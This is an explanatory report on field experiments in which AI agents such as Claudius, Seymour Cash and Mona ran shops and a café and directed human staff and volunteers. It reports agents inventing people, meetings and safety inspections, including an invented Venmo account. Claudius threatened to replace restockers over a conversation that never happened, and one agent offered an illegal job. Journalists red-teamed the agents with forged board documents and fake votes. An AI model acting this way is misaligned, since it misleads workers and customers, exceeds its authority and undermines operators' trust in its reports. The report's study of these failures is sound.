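# Field experiments in which AI agents directed human workers and volunteers

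## What the experiments are and who ran them

Since 2025 a handful of organisations have run field experiments in which an AI agent directs people. An agent here is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that has tools and a goal and chooses its own next steps over many hours or days. The goals were real-world tasks: running a shop, opening a café, holding a public event, cleaning up a park and raising money for charity. The agents could search the web and write messages, and some could spend money, but none had a body, so they had to hire, instruct or persuade people to do any physical work.

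Two groups ran the main experiments. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, set up the shops and the café, at first with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI Digest, a research initiative, runs the AI Village, where a group of agents pursues goals in public view.

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal newsroom received one of Andon's vending machines. Joanna Stern, the reporter who had agreed to host it, described it in an article republished by To Vima as a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment, but no sensors or door locks. The agent, Claudius, decided what to order and what to charge. Because Claudius could not open boxes or detect what was on the shelves, Stern took in the deliveries, loaded the crisps, cans and sweets, and logged what was inside. If she had miscounted, Claudius would have kept selling from an inaccurate stock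 list.

Every experiment of this kind has someone in Stern's position. How often people did what the agent asked, and what went wrong, depends partly on the agent's decisions and partly on people's reasons for going along with them. Someone can faithfully carry out a foolish order or have no reason to answer a sensible request.

### How an agent acts and remembers

A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software, called the scaffold, that supplies its instructions, tools, notes and reminders. A tool is an action that the scaffold carries out when the model requests it in a set format, such as searching the web, sending an email, changing a price or clicking a point on the screen. Binksmith describes the agent's cycle in *How the AI Village works*. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with its situation,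 its available tools and recent events. The model picks a tool. The server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt that includes it.

An agent's tools therefore determine what it can do and whom it can reach. In the shop described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the email tool could not send real email, and the agent's requests for labour and stock went to Andon Labs. The agent later got better tools, but *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, explains that the company still withheld a payment interface so that a human would check each purchase.

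A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and weeks of orders and chat messages do not fit in it. Operators therefore give the agent a memory, which consists of notes that it saves and rereads. In the AI Village, the scaffold prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down what to keep. The agent then starts a fresh session with only those notes and the latest events. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to condense them.

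An agent loses some information each time it rewrites its notes. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, distinguishes plain forgetting from a fault that is harder to notice in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agent keeps a note such as "issue resolved" but drops the doubt once attached to it, then acts on the note as settled fact. At the extreme, it fills a gap with a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. In these experiments other people may act on a hallucination, as when Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

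The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the experiment, pays for it and can step in. An operator intervention is any step that corrects, unblocks or redirects the agent during the run. Disclosure means telling a person that the one asking, interviewing or managing them is an AI. Practice varied even within one company, Andon. The job advertisement for its Stockholm café said in the first line that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The agent at its San Francisco shop told candidates it was an AI when they asked directly but did not always begin by saying so, according to Andon's website, quoted in Leib's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026).

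### The deployments

Project Vend began in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the AI agent Claudius ran a small fridge with some baskets on top for about a month in spring 2025. The second phase used newer models and added a second agent as chief executive and machines in New York and London. By then Anthropic's staff had largely tired of trying to trick Claudius, and the company took the experiment to the Wall Street Journal for three weeks of red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses).

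In 2026 Andon Labs moved to storefront businesses. RetailOwner's *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports that for Andon Market in San Francisco, the founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account, and gave an agent named Luna a debit card and the task of turning a profit. PBS's *The barista is human* reports that the Stockholm café opened in mid-April under an agent named Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. The café started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000. By June Andon had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café, which was still open in November, when Tuutti (2026) reported on it in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

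Claudius and Mona are names for roles that different models have filled at different times. Readers can't tell which model a statement about "Mona" concerns unless it includes a date.

| Deployment | Operator | Model | Goal | People the agent relied on | Their motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, from spring 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 | Profit from a small office shop | Mainly Andon Labs staff, who stocked it | Part of their job |
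| Wall Street Journal newsroom, November–December 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | Profit from a vending machine | A reporter, who stocked it | Curiosity and a story to write |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, April 2026 | Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Profit from a shop | Two full-time employees; contractors | Pay |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Andon Labs | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | Run a café that pays its way | Baristas; contractors | Pay |
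| AI Village, from April 2025 | AI Digest | Four models at first; 27 agents by mid-2026 | A new one every week or few weeks | Volunteers, donors and strangers | Interest or goodwill; some had no motive, since nobody had asked them beforehand |

The earlier history is short. In 2023, testers examining GPT-4 before its release reported that the model had got help from a worker hired online. Andon Labs was founded the same year. Before putting an agent in charge of a real fridge, it built Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending business without relying on human workers. All five deployments in the table began in 2025 or 2026, though there may have been smaller trials in 2024.

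Andon has a stake in how its own agents perform. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, opens with the claim that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and says the company aims to build a "Safe Autonomous Organization". That aim gives Andon a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected so it can observe them, and also a commercial interest in agents that manage on their own.

### Four relations between agent and person

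The significance of a person doing what an agent asks depends on what they get for doing it and what they would have lost by refusing.

Operators supplied some of the labour. Under Claudius's instructions, people at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free. The fee was a cost in the shop's accounts, but the workers were Andon's own staff, who had consented to the work as part of their jobs. They could turn down a request, but turning down all of them would have ended their own project. Stern was in much the same position, except that a newspaper paid her. She had said yes to Anthropic before the machine arrived, and she wanted to see what would happen. Under these conditions, a well-stocked machine is weak evidence that an agent can get people to work, but better evidence about whether it asked for the right things.

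Andon Market and the café have hired employees. The agent advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and made the offers, but it cannot be party to a contract. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the two workers at Andon Market are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. As the legal employer, Andon signs the contract and owes the wages, no matter who gives the daily orders. Employees consent when they take the job, and how informed that consent is depends on disclosure. Afterwards they can argue with an instruction or resign, but repeatedly ignoring a manager would ordinarily put their job at risk, so they comply mostly because the operator pays them. Contractors are freer to refuse because they are paid by the job and can decline the next one.

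The AI Village's agents needed volunteers in May 2025, when they had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and again for a park clean-up. Volunteers are unpaid and have no obligation to the agents, so they can refuse to sign up, fail to turn up or leave early without penalty, and usually do so without telling anyone. A volunteer who crosses town because an agent asked is therefore better evidence of persuasion than a paid barista who opens on time. But volunteers may come out of curiosity about the AI, and an agent that relies on its novelty may find less goodwill by its tenth event.

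Agents also contact strangers who have not agreed to take part and are not paid. Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, received an email from the AI Village thanking him for his contributions to computing. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Pike did not appreciate it. Recipients can delete such a message, but only after it has taken some of their time. If they don't reply, their silence is hard to interpret, because they may have refused or may never have seen the email.

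Customers fall outside these four relations because they buy from the agent and do no work for it. They still matter because many customers in the office shops were testing the agent's limits.

### How the AI Village works

Unlike the shops, which each have a fixed business, the Village has one that changes. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. Each agent in the Village has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account with email, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The agents talk in a group chat. As their number grew, staff usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the other models.

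Staff set the goals, usually on a Monday, by posting a message in the chat and adding a reminder to each agent's standing instructions. Some goals are collaborative and some competitive, and in certain weeks the agents choose their own. Few of the goals on AI Digest's published timeline required people to take part. In 2025 the agents had to raise money for charity (from 2 April), gather the 100 guests (from 16 May), sell merchandise (from 26 June), run an experiment on human subjects (from 8 September) and reduce global poverty (from 20 October). In other weeks they played games, took personality tests or built websites, which they could in principle do without human help.

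The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. AI Digest raised this to three hours on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October, and by mid-2026 there were 27 agents running for eight hours each weekday. Durations in calendar days can therefore mislead. The goal of gathering 100 people lasted from day 45 to day 78, but the timeline lists only 48 hours of running time for it.

Until August 2025 any viewer could write in the agents' chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on side errands and sometimes trolled them. According to Binksmith, the early models used computers so badly that they needed the help, and staff closed the chat once newer models could act independently. The chat was still open during the charity drive of April 2025 and the gathering that followed, so a good idea or a fix for a stuck agent could have come from a viewer. After August the agents'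 plans are more likely to be their own, although people can still email them.

Staff could also message the agents. Binksmith estimates that they sent one opening message and perhaps one to four steering messages a week, mostly to fix technical faults, explain something missing from the instructions, or redirect agents that had strayed far from the goal. That estimate assumes 20 running hours a week. A later version of the AI Village FAQ gives the eight-hour day but repeats the old figure, so the rate of intervention on the longer schedule is uncertain. Kozobarich also mentions that the scaffold automatically nudges idle agents.

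A poor scaffold could make a good model look incompetent, so staff informally checked whether the Village's did. They added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months. The Village's general-purpose scaffold is therefore less likely to have been holding that model back, though Binksmith grants that a scaffold built for a particular task would probably do better at it.

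Before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text for approval through a tool. Staff approve the message only if they expect it to provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced this rule after seeing agents overestimate that value or ignore it. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. Where the rule applies, strangers receive only messages that a human has judged worth sending, so their responses don't show how people would respond to messages the agents sent unchecked.

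## Setting up an agent that depends on people: the first Project Vend shop

Unlike the Village's agents, the agent in the first Project Vend shop could reach only two groups of people, the Anthropic employees who bought from it and the Andon Labs employees who supplied and stocked it. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius. Sherry dates the run from 13 March to 17 April 2025 in *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*. Anthropic published enough about the setup for a reader to consider how each choice affected the result.

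### From a simulated machine to a real one

The shop grew out of a simulation. In *Vending-Bench*, Andon's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), gave language models $500 and an imaginary vending machine, which a second software agent stocked in place of a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one human who tried the task, but every model failed in some runs. Andon has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers and failed deliveries. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in that year. In a separate version where agents compete with each other, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

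Backlund and Petersson wanted to try the same thing with real goods. They expected people to vandalise a machine in a public place, so they asked for space in the office of Anthropic, which was already paying them for other tests. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, they recall building the first version in about three days by taking the Vending-Bench code and replacing the simulated parts. Because they had built it so quickly, the agent was hard to restart later.

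They also hadn't planned for customers to order anything. They had pictured Claudius studying which snacks sold, buying more of those and testing replacements for the rest. Once people could talk to it, they asked for unusual items, and those requests drove most of the shop's activity.

### The choices in the setup

The operators used the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to tell Claudius that it owned a vending machine. It had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. They also gave it a starting balance, the addresses of the machine and the storeroom, and a limit on order sizes based on capacity, which was about 10 products per slot and about 30 of each product in the storeroom. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published sets no minimum margin and no rule about discounts, which suggests that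 the operators left both to the model.

**Labour.** The prompt told Claudius that it could call on "the kind humans at Andon Labs", with an hourly fee for physical work and no charge for questions. The fee gives the agent a reason to combine errands. Free questions matter because the agent cannot see the shelf and would otherwise have to guess whether a delivery has arrived. In Vending-Bench, the usual failure began when an agent assumed that goods had arrived because their expected delivery date had come. It tried to restock the machine that morning, got an error because the goods were not there yet, and treated the error as a crisis.

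Anthropic published the prompt with the fee and the opening balance blanked out, so outsiders can't work out how much of the shop's loss came from labour costs.

Claudius wrote its own notes on information such as the current balance and projected cash flow, so the notes were only as accurate as the messages it had been producing. Anthropic later called learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase and suggested adding software to keep a record of each customer.

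Customers wrote to Claudius in Slack, the office chat system, to ask for products and to report delays or other problems. A customer standing at the fridge could tell the agent what was missing, which it couldn't see for itself. Anyone in the office could also bargain with it at any hour.

Claudius could change prices on the iPad self-checkout without going through anyone, but it needed a person for everything else that happened at the fridge.

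### What Andon staged

The goods, customers and money were real, but Claudius's emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Lewis-Kraus describes the arrangement a little differently in *What Is Claude?*, his New Yorker article about Anthropic. He writes that messages to wholesalers went to Andon's staff first, as a precaution that turned out to be justified.

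Using a staged wholesaler spares outside businesses from confused orders and lets a person see each purchase before the shop spends any money. But it also removes several problems a real shop could face. A real supplier might ignore the email, demand a minimum order or decline to deal with an AI, while Andon had agreed to take part and would always answer eventually.

The staging also makes it hard to tell how much of the work of running the shop Claudius did itself. Anthropic gives no count of operator interventions for this phase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines, several running newer models, gives some idea of the likely level. Andon still restocked for a fee when an agent asked, still had a person complete each purchase, and described its intervention as "regular". The first shop had the crudest tools of any of them, so its staff probably intervened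 at least as much.

### One order, from request to shelf

The steps below show how a typical order proceeds, such as one for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. They come from Anthropic's description of the tools and its diagram of the shop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reproduces the diagram.

| Step | What Claudius decided | What a person did |
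|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing yet | An Anthropic employee asked for the cube in Slack |
| Sourcing | Whether to stock it, and where to look for a supplier on the web | Nothing |
| Quote | The price and any discount | The customer accepted or haggled |
| Purchase | What to order, how many and when, in an email to the "wholesaler" | Andon staff received the email and obtained the goods, which a retailer delivered |
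| Restocking | When to ask for help, at the hourly fee | An Andon employee went to the office and filled the shelf |
| Sale | The price on the checkout | The customer took the cube and paid |

If the cube was late, Claudius may have forgotten to send the email, Andon may not have acted on it, the retailer may have been slow, or the cube may have been sitting in the storeroom waiting for someone to carry it over. A human shopkeeper would go and look, but Claudius had only messages to go on. Because Andon filled two of the roles, news of delays at both the supplier and the shelf came through the same few people.

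### Results

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. After someone suggested that it take pre-orders for special items, it announced in Slack a "Custom Concierge" service. It refused requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances.

It was much worse at charging for what it found. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15, which would have left $85 before delivery and labour. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once during the run, when it moved Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer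 pointed this out.

Metal cubes hurt the shop's finances most. One employee's light-hearted request started a trend, and Claudius sold the cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. Lewis-Kraus reports that selling cubes at a discount cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who one employee estimated were 99% of its customers. After some discussion, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

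Claudius directed customers' payments to an invented account on Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic does not say how much money was misdirected. Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius itself paid into the account, which would be a different and more expensive fault, but Anthropic's first-hand version is safer to rely on.

By Sherry's figures, the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770, a loss of 23% in five weeks. Apart from their hourly fee, the restockers can account for little of the loss, since the cubes would have sold below cost even if they had carried out every instruction perfectly. The unfulfilled orders that several customers complained about may be an exception, but no published account explains why those orders went unfulfilled.

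Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to agree to customers' requests. Petersson gives a similar account in the Latent Space interview. He and Backlund had wanted an entrepreneur that would stock a requested item if, say, five other people wanted it too, but Claudius did whatever each person asked. The operators had given it one line about profit in the prompt, and no firmer rule, to counter its training and a steady stream of requests.

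### The quarrel with Andon's staff

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

Lewis-Kraus describes what appears to be more of the same dispute. After the complaints about unfulfilled orders, Claudius emailed Andon's management to report the "unprofessional language and tone" of the employee who was supposed to be helping it. It also claimed to have phoned Andon's main office. Backlund replied that it had hallucinated the call and that Andon didn't have a main office. Claudius then insisted that it had visited in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. In Anthropic's version, Claudius said it had gone there to sign the original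 contract.

Claudius could not have carried out its threat to change restockers, though it had no way to find this out. Its email could only reach Andon, so a letter to a rival firm would have gone to the people it was trying to replace. If it had had working email and a choice of contractors, someone might have lost their job because of a conversation that never took place.

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security where it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius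 gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

So the episode ended with another hallucination, which the agent recorded in its notes. An operator who sees an agent behaving normally again may assume that it has corrected the error, when it has only invented an explanation that lets it resume work. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone removed the entry.

According to the Project Vend report, it is unclear what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. The report describes parts of the setup as "somewhat deceptive" and says Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, the operators had told Claudius that it was using email, but it discovered that it was communicating over Slack. This could plausibly have contributed to the confusion, but nobody tested it by running the shop again with an honest description.

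Anthropic also sees the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models become over long contexts, but the evidence that length itself is the cause is mixed. For nine models in Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the agent's memory filled up, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Yet in the later interview, Backlund recalled that the models broke down when their context windows were very full, and he described this as almost the main lesson of the test. I would normally trust the measurement over the recollection, but nine averages are too few to settle much.

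The simulation is more useful for showing how such disputes start. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day with growing demands, and eventually gave him one second to pay. Claudius's dispute was milder, but it also began with a false record about restocking, and it got worse when the person concerned corrected that record. If the operators had kept a log of deliveries and visits that Claudius could read but not edit, Andon's staff could have cited it instead of relying on their word alone.

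### Anthropic's forecast of AI middle managers

Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, but still concluded that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon". It reasoned that better instructions and tools could fix many of the failures, and that the models were improving quickly. It added that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, only competitive with a human at a lower cost in some cases.

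A middle manager takes a target from above, gives work to other people and answers for the outcome. The shop offers some evidence that an AI agent can do the second. Claudius noticed when stock ran low and ordered more, and people bought and shelved goods on its instructions for five weeks. Its one recorded dispute with them was about a colleague who didn't exist. It did badly on its target, and the discount codes are a worse sign than the loss, because Claudius acknowledged the problem and then went back to offering discounts.

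The shop's results could not show whether the faults were fixable, because Anthropic and Andon ran it only once, with one model and one set of tools. Nobody ran the same fridge with a human manager or an improved scaffold for comparison. Anthropic was confident the faults could be fixed because it had seen better tools quickly raise a model's performance in other domains, which is a fair basis for a forecast. The point about cost has even less evidence behind it, since Anthropic published neither the labour fee nor the cost of running the model.

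Later events supported the forecast more than the shop did. In August 2025, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had yet made a meaningful profit. By June 2026, after the second phase, Andon had put agents in charge of hired employees. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson by then said of the office machine that he didn't think humans could do much better. But Petersson sells this technology, and people were still doing the physical work.

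Even a profitable first phase would have shown little about whether an agent can persuade people to work for it. Andon had found the restockers, agreed their pay and given them a reason to help before the shop opened, so Claudius did not have to. Andon's staff would probably have filled the fridge just as readily if the requests had been badly written. Anthropic reports no case of a restocker refusing. Claudius had to bargain only with its customers, who usually got their way. To study persuasion, an operator would have to let the helpers turn down a job or ask for more money, and record how often they did.

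## When customers pushed the agent around

An agent that directs workers also has to refuse some customers' requests. Claudius told Andon's staff what to buy and stock, so if a customer talked it into an order, the staff ended up carrying out that customer's wishes at the shop's expense. The discounts in the first phase were a mild example. Over the rest of 2025, customers got agents to promise one of them $50,000 in credit, recognise a colleague as the new chief executive and order a live fish.

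Much of the pressure was deliberate. By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and more than 500 people had used them. The company reported that on most days, people at every site tried several times to fool the agent or jailbreak it (talk it out of its rules). It welcomed this as free safety testing but conceded that it made the experiment less realistic. Ordinary shoppers would rarely argue with a vending machine at length, and a fraudster who stood to gain real money might try harder than anyone at Anthropic did.

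### The rebuilt shop

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to 4.5. Most of the other changes were to the scaffold, because Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping or add defences against manipulation. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to set itself reminders. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund adds that one agent had been trying to follow many Slack conversations at once, so Andon split it into parallel branches, one per conversation, that shared some memory.

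The operators also changed Claudius's prompt to require it to check the price and delivery date with its research tools before replying to a request. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most. It probably helped against hagglers too, since Claudius now had a known cost to compare with their offers.

Another new tool created payment links, which let Claudius collect payment before placing an order. The shop no longer ended up with odd items that customers had requested as a joke and then lost interest in.

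The shop's finances improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Branded stress balls, the most popular custom item, earned a margin of more than 40%. Some products still did badly, such as hats with the shop's own name on them, which sold at a loss of about 50%. Anthropic says it isn't sure why the hats were so cheap.

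It is hard to say which change produced the steady profits, because the operators kept adjusting the setup for months, with no clean break between the two phases. The profits began at about the time Sonnet 4.5 came out, since AI Digest reports that the model joined its Village on 30 September 2025. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would make the shop look better run even if Claudius was no firmer than before.

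### A chief executive built on the same model

The operators' most direct response to Claudius's generosity was to put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of it. Petersson recalls in the Latent Space interview that he and Backlund prompted Seymour heavily to put profit first. Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel for the agents.

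Seymour's messages were strict. In one, it required its own approval for all financial decisions, banned any price with a margin under 50%, and set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. That was roughly what all seven of Andon's machines had sold in total by late August. Seymour listed sales so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, understating the gap by $63.55.

Anthropic published these figures on what happened once Seymour was in charge:

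| Measure | After the CEO agent arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Three times as many |
| Store credits | Twice as many |
| Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of a customer | Over 100 denied, about eight times as many approved |

The other rows mostly offset the apparent discipline in the first two. If Seymour denied a little over 100 requests, it approved more than 800, or about eight in nine. Refunds and store credits also cost the shop more than discounts. On a $20 item, a 10% discount costs $2 and a full refund costs $20, so one extra refund cancels the savings from ten avoided discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

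Some of the refunds may have gone to customers whose orders never arrived, and a well-run shop would pay those too. Anthropic doesn't separate them from refunds that customers got only by persuading the agent, and it gives no dollar amounts, so the net effect of the CEO is unknown.

Anthropic attributes Seymour's leniency to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius. A second check helps only when it catches mistakes the first one missed, and two copies of one model, trained in the same way to be helpful, tend to find the same requests reasonable. Seymour also often heard a customer's case from Claudius, which the customer had already persuaded. According to Backlund, Seymour would begin by defending the margins, Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the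 same view.

In one Andon Labs deployment with a CEO and two agents below it, the CEO approved most of what the agents asked for, so they had little need to disobey. Andon Labs reported that neither had tried to overrule or sidestep a decision in months of operation, so open disobedience does not seem to have been the problem.

Petersson also hypothesizes that when two agents talk to each other for hours, their context windows fill with their own messages and hold less from outside, so they drift back towards acting like the assistants they were trained to be. The operators sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Seymour had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Seymour celebrated a run of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Firmer prompting eventually stopped these exchanges.

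The same tendency affected how a CEO agent treated the people it depended on. Andon's staff processed refunds by hand, and once they were slow to respond while customers were asking for their money. After about half an hour without a reply, the CEO agent declared a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks. A human manager might have told the customers that the refunds would be late.

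Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered the T-shirts, hats and other branded goods that employees kept requesting. It had its own design tools and products, which left Claudius free to deal with food and drink. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, partly because Andon bought a laser etching machine to put logos on them. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear division of work. Unlike Seymour, which repeated a judgement Claudius had already made, Clothius gave the shop a new skill.

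With newer models, Seymour and Claudius also settled into separate jobs. By June 2026, according to Backlund, Seymour was running new projects such as a mystery box while Claudius handled daily requests, and Claudius was less likely to quote too low a price. They still had trouble coordinating. Seymour once ordered Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the purchase before reading the message. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders.

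### What employees talked the agents into

The most expensive promise on record came from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, described in Andon's August 2025 report. The agent had announced a Happy Hour with everything at $1, and it offered a customer $50 of future credit for $1. Another customer, whom Andon calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, and Ben told it to do the sum correctly. It then agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and moments later let him pay the $1,000 from that credit.

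During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The orders would have cost about $493,000 to fulfil, against $40 in revenue. The agent took this seriously only after someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It then sent Andon an urgent request for guidance, which still listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection". It eventually cancelled the orders.

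Another customer had persuaded this agent to begin each message with scores for the customer's trust and business value. Andon thought the agent was working harder to raise those scores than to make a profit. The request had given the agent a new target to pursue alongside the operator's, even though asking for a score or a particular emoji sounds harmless and Anthropic's staff made similar requests for fun.

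At Anthropic, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour was enthusiastic and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly, and the two sides would settle any difference between the agreed and actual prices. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. The plan was illegal under a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures, but neither agent noticed until another employee told them. Seymour then cancelled the deal and apologised.

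Claudius ran the vote to name the CEO agent but had no way to check who had voted. Petersson recalls that one man claimed Tim Cook had assured him that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, and Claudius credited it with 164,000 votes. In Anthropic's account, an employee named Mihir proposed the name "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir himself had won the job.

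Accounts differ on how his term ended. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour, while Petersson remembers that the human CEO resigned the next day. In both accounts, a person had to undo the result. The customers had changed whom Claudius took orders from without asking it for money or goods, and that change could have been worth more than any discount.

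In a third incident, an employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then asked the employee who had reported the thefts to become its security officer, offering $10 an hour. The offer was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. When another employee pointed this out, Claudius backed down and said the appointment would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

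The security job was the closest an agent in the office shops came to hiring a worker on its own initiative. After a customer mentioned thefts, Claudius offered the job without checking whether they had happened or whether it could lawfully hire someone. If the employee had needed the money and the shop had been able to pay, the employee might have accepted illegal terms in good faith.

Agents also made false statements to satisfy whoever was asking. Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure that prices were fair. It described a pricing team, and when he asked for names, it invented four people. It also summarized a monthly safety inspection that had never taken place and linked to a file that did not exist. For people working under an agent, this is more serious than selling a tungsten cube too cheaply. Andon says practically all the deception it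 found consisted of agents making things up to please customers.

### The newsroom test

The Wall Street Journal's reporters tried both setups from Anthropic's office. In the first, Claudius worked alone on the older model, and in the second it ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour as its boss.

In the newspaper's account, as retold by Wilkins in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Claudius began as a fairly firm shopkeeper. It started with $1,000 and took requests over Slack. At first a person approved its orders, and later it could spend up to $80 on an order by itself. When a journalist asked for a PlayStation 5, Claudius replied that it would not order one "under any conditions".

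Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to run an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything in the machine would be free. Another journalist convinced it that charging for goods at all broke the newspaper's rules, and prices went to zero. Others talked it out of selling only snacks. It ordered wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation it had earlier refused to buy, justifying the console as a marketing expense, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

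A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so under the rules Wilkins describes, someone should have had to approve the order. Neither account explains who did or why. The person may have let it through to see what would happen, which would be reasonable in a red-teaming exercise but would also make the purchase partly a human decision.

At first, Seymour stopped the free promotion and announced that it would wait for sales to resume. Long responded with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and temporarily halted all for-profit vending. Wilkins writes that Seymour resisted for a while before giving in, but The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. Claudius then made everything free again, and the test ended after three weeks.

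The size of the loss is uncertain. The Decoder reports a loss of more than $1,000, which would have used up the opening balance. Wilkins says the shop finished about $1,000 in debt, which would mean a loss of around $2,000. Neither gives separate losses for the two setups.

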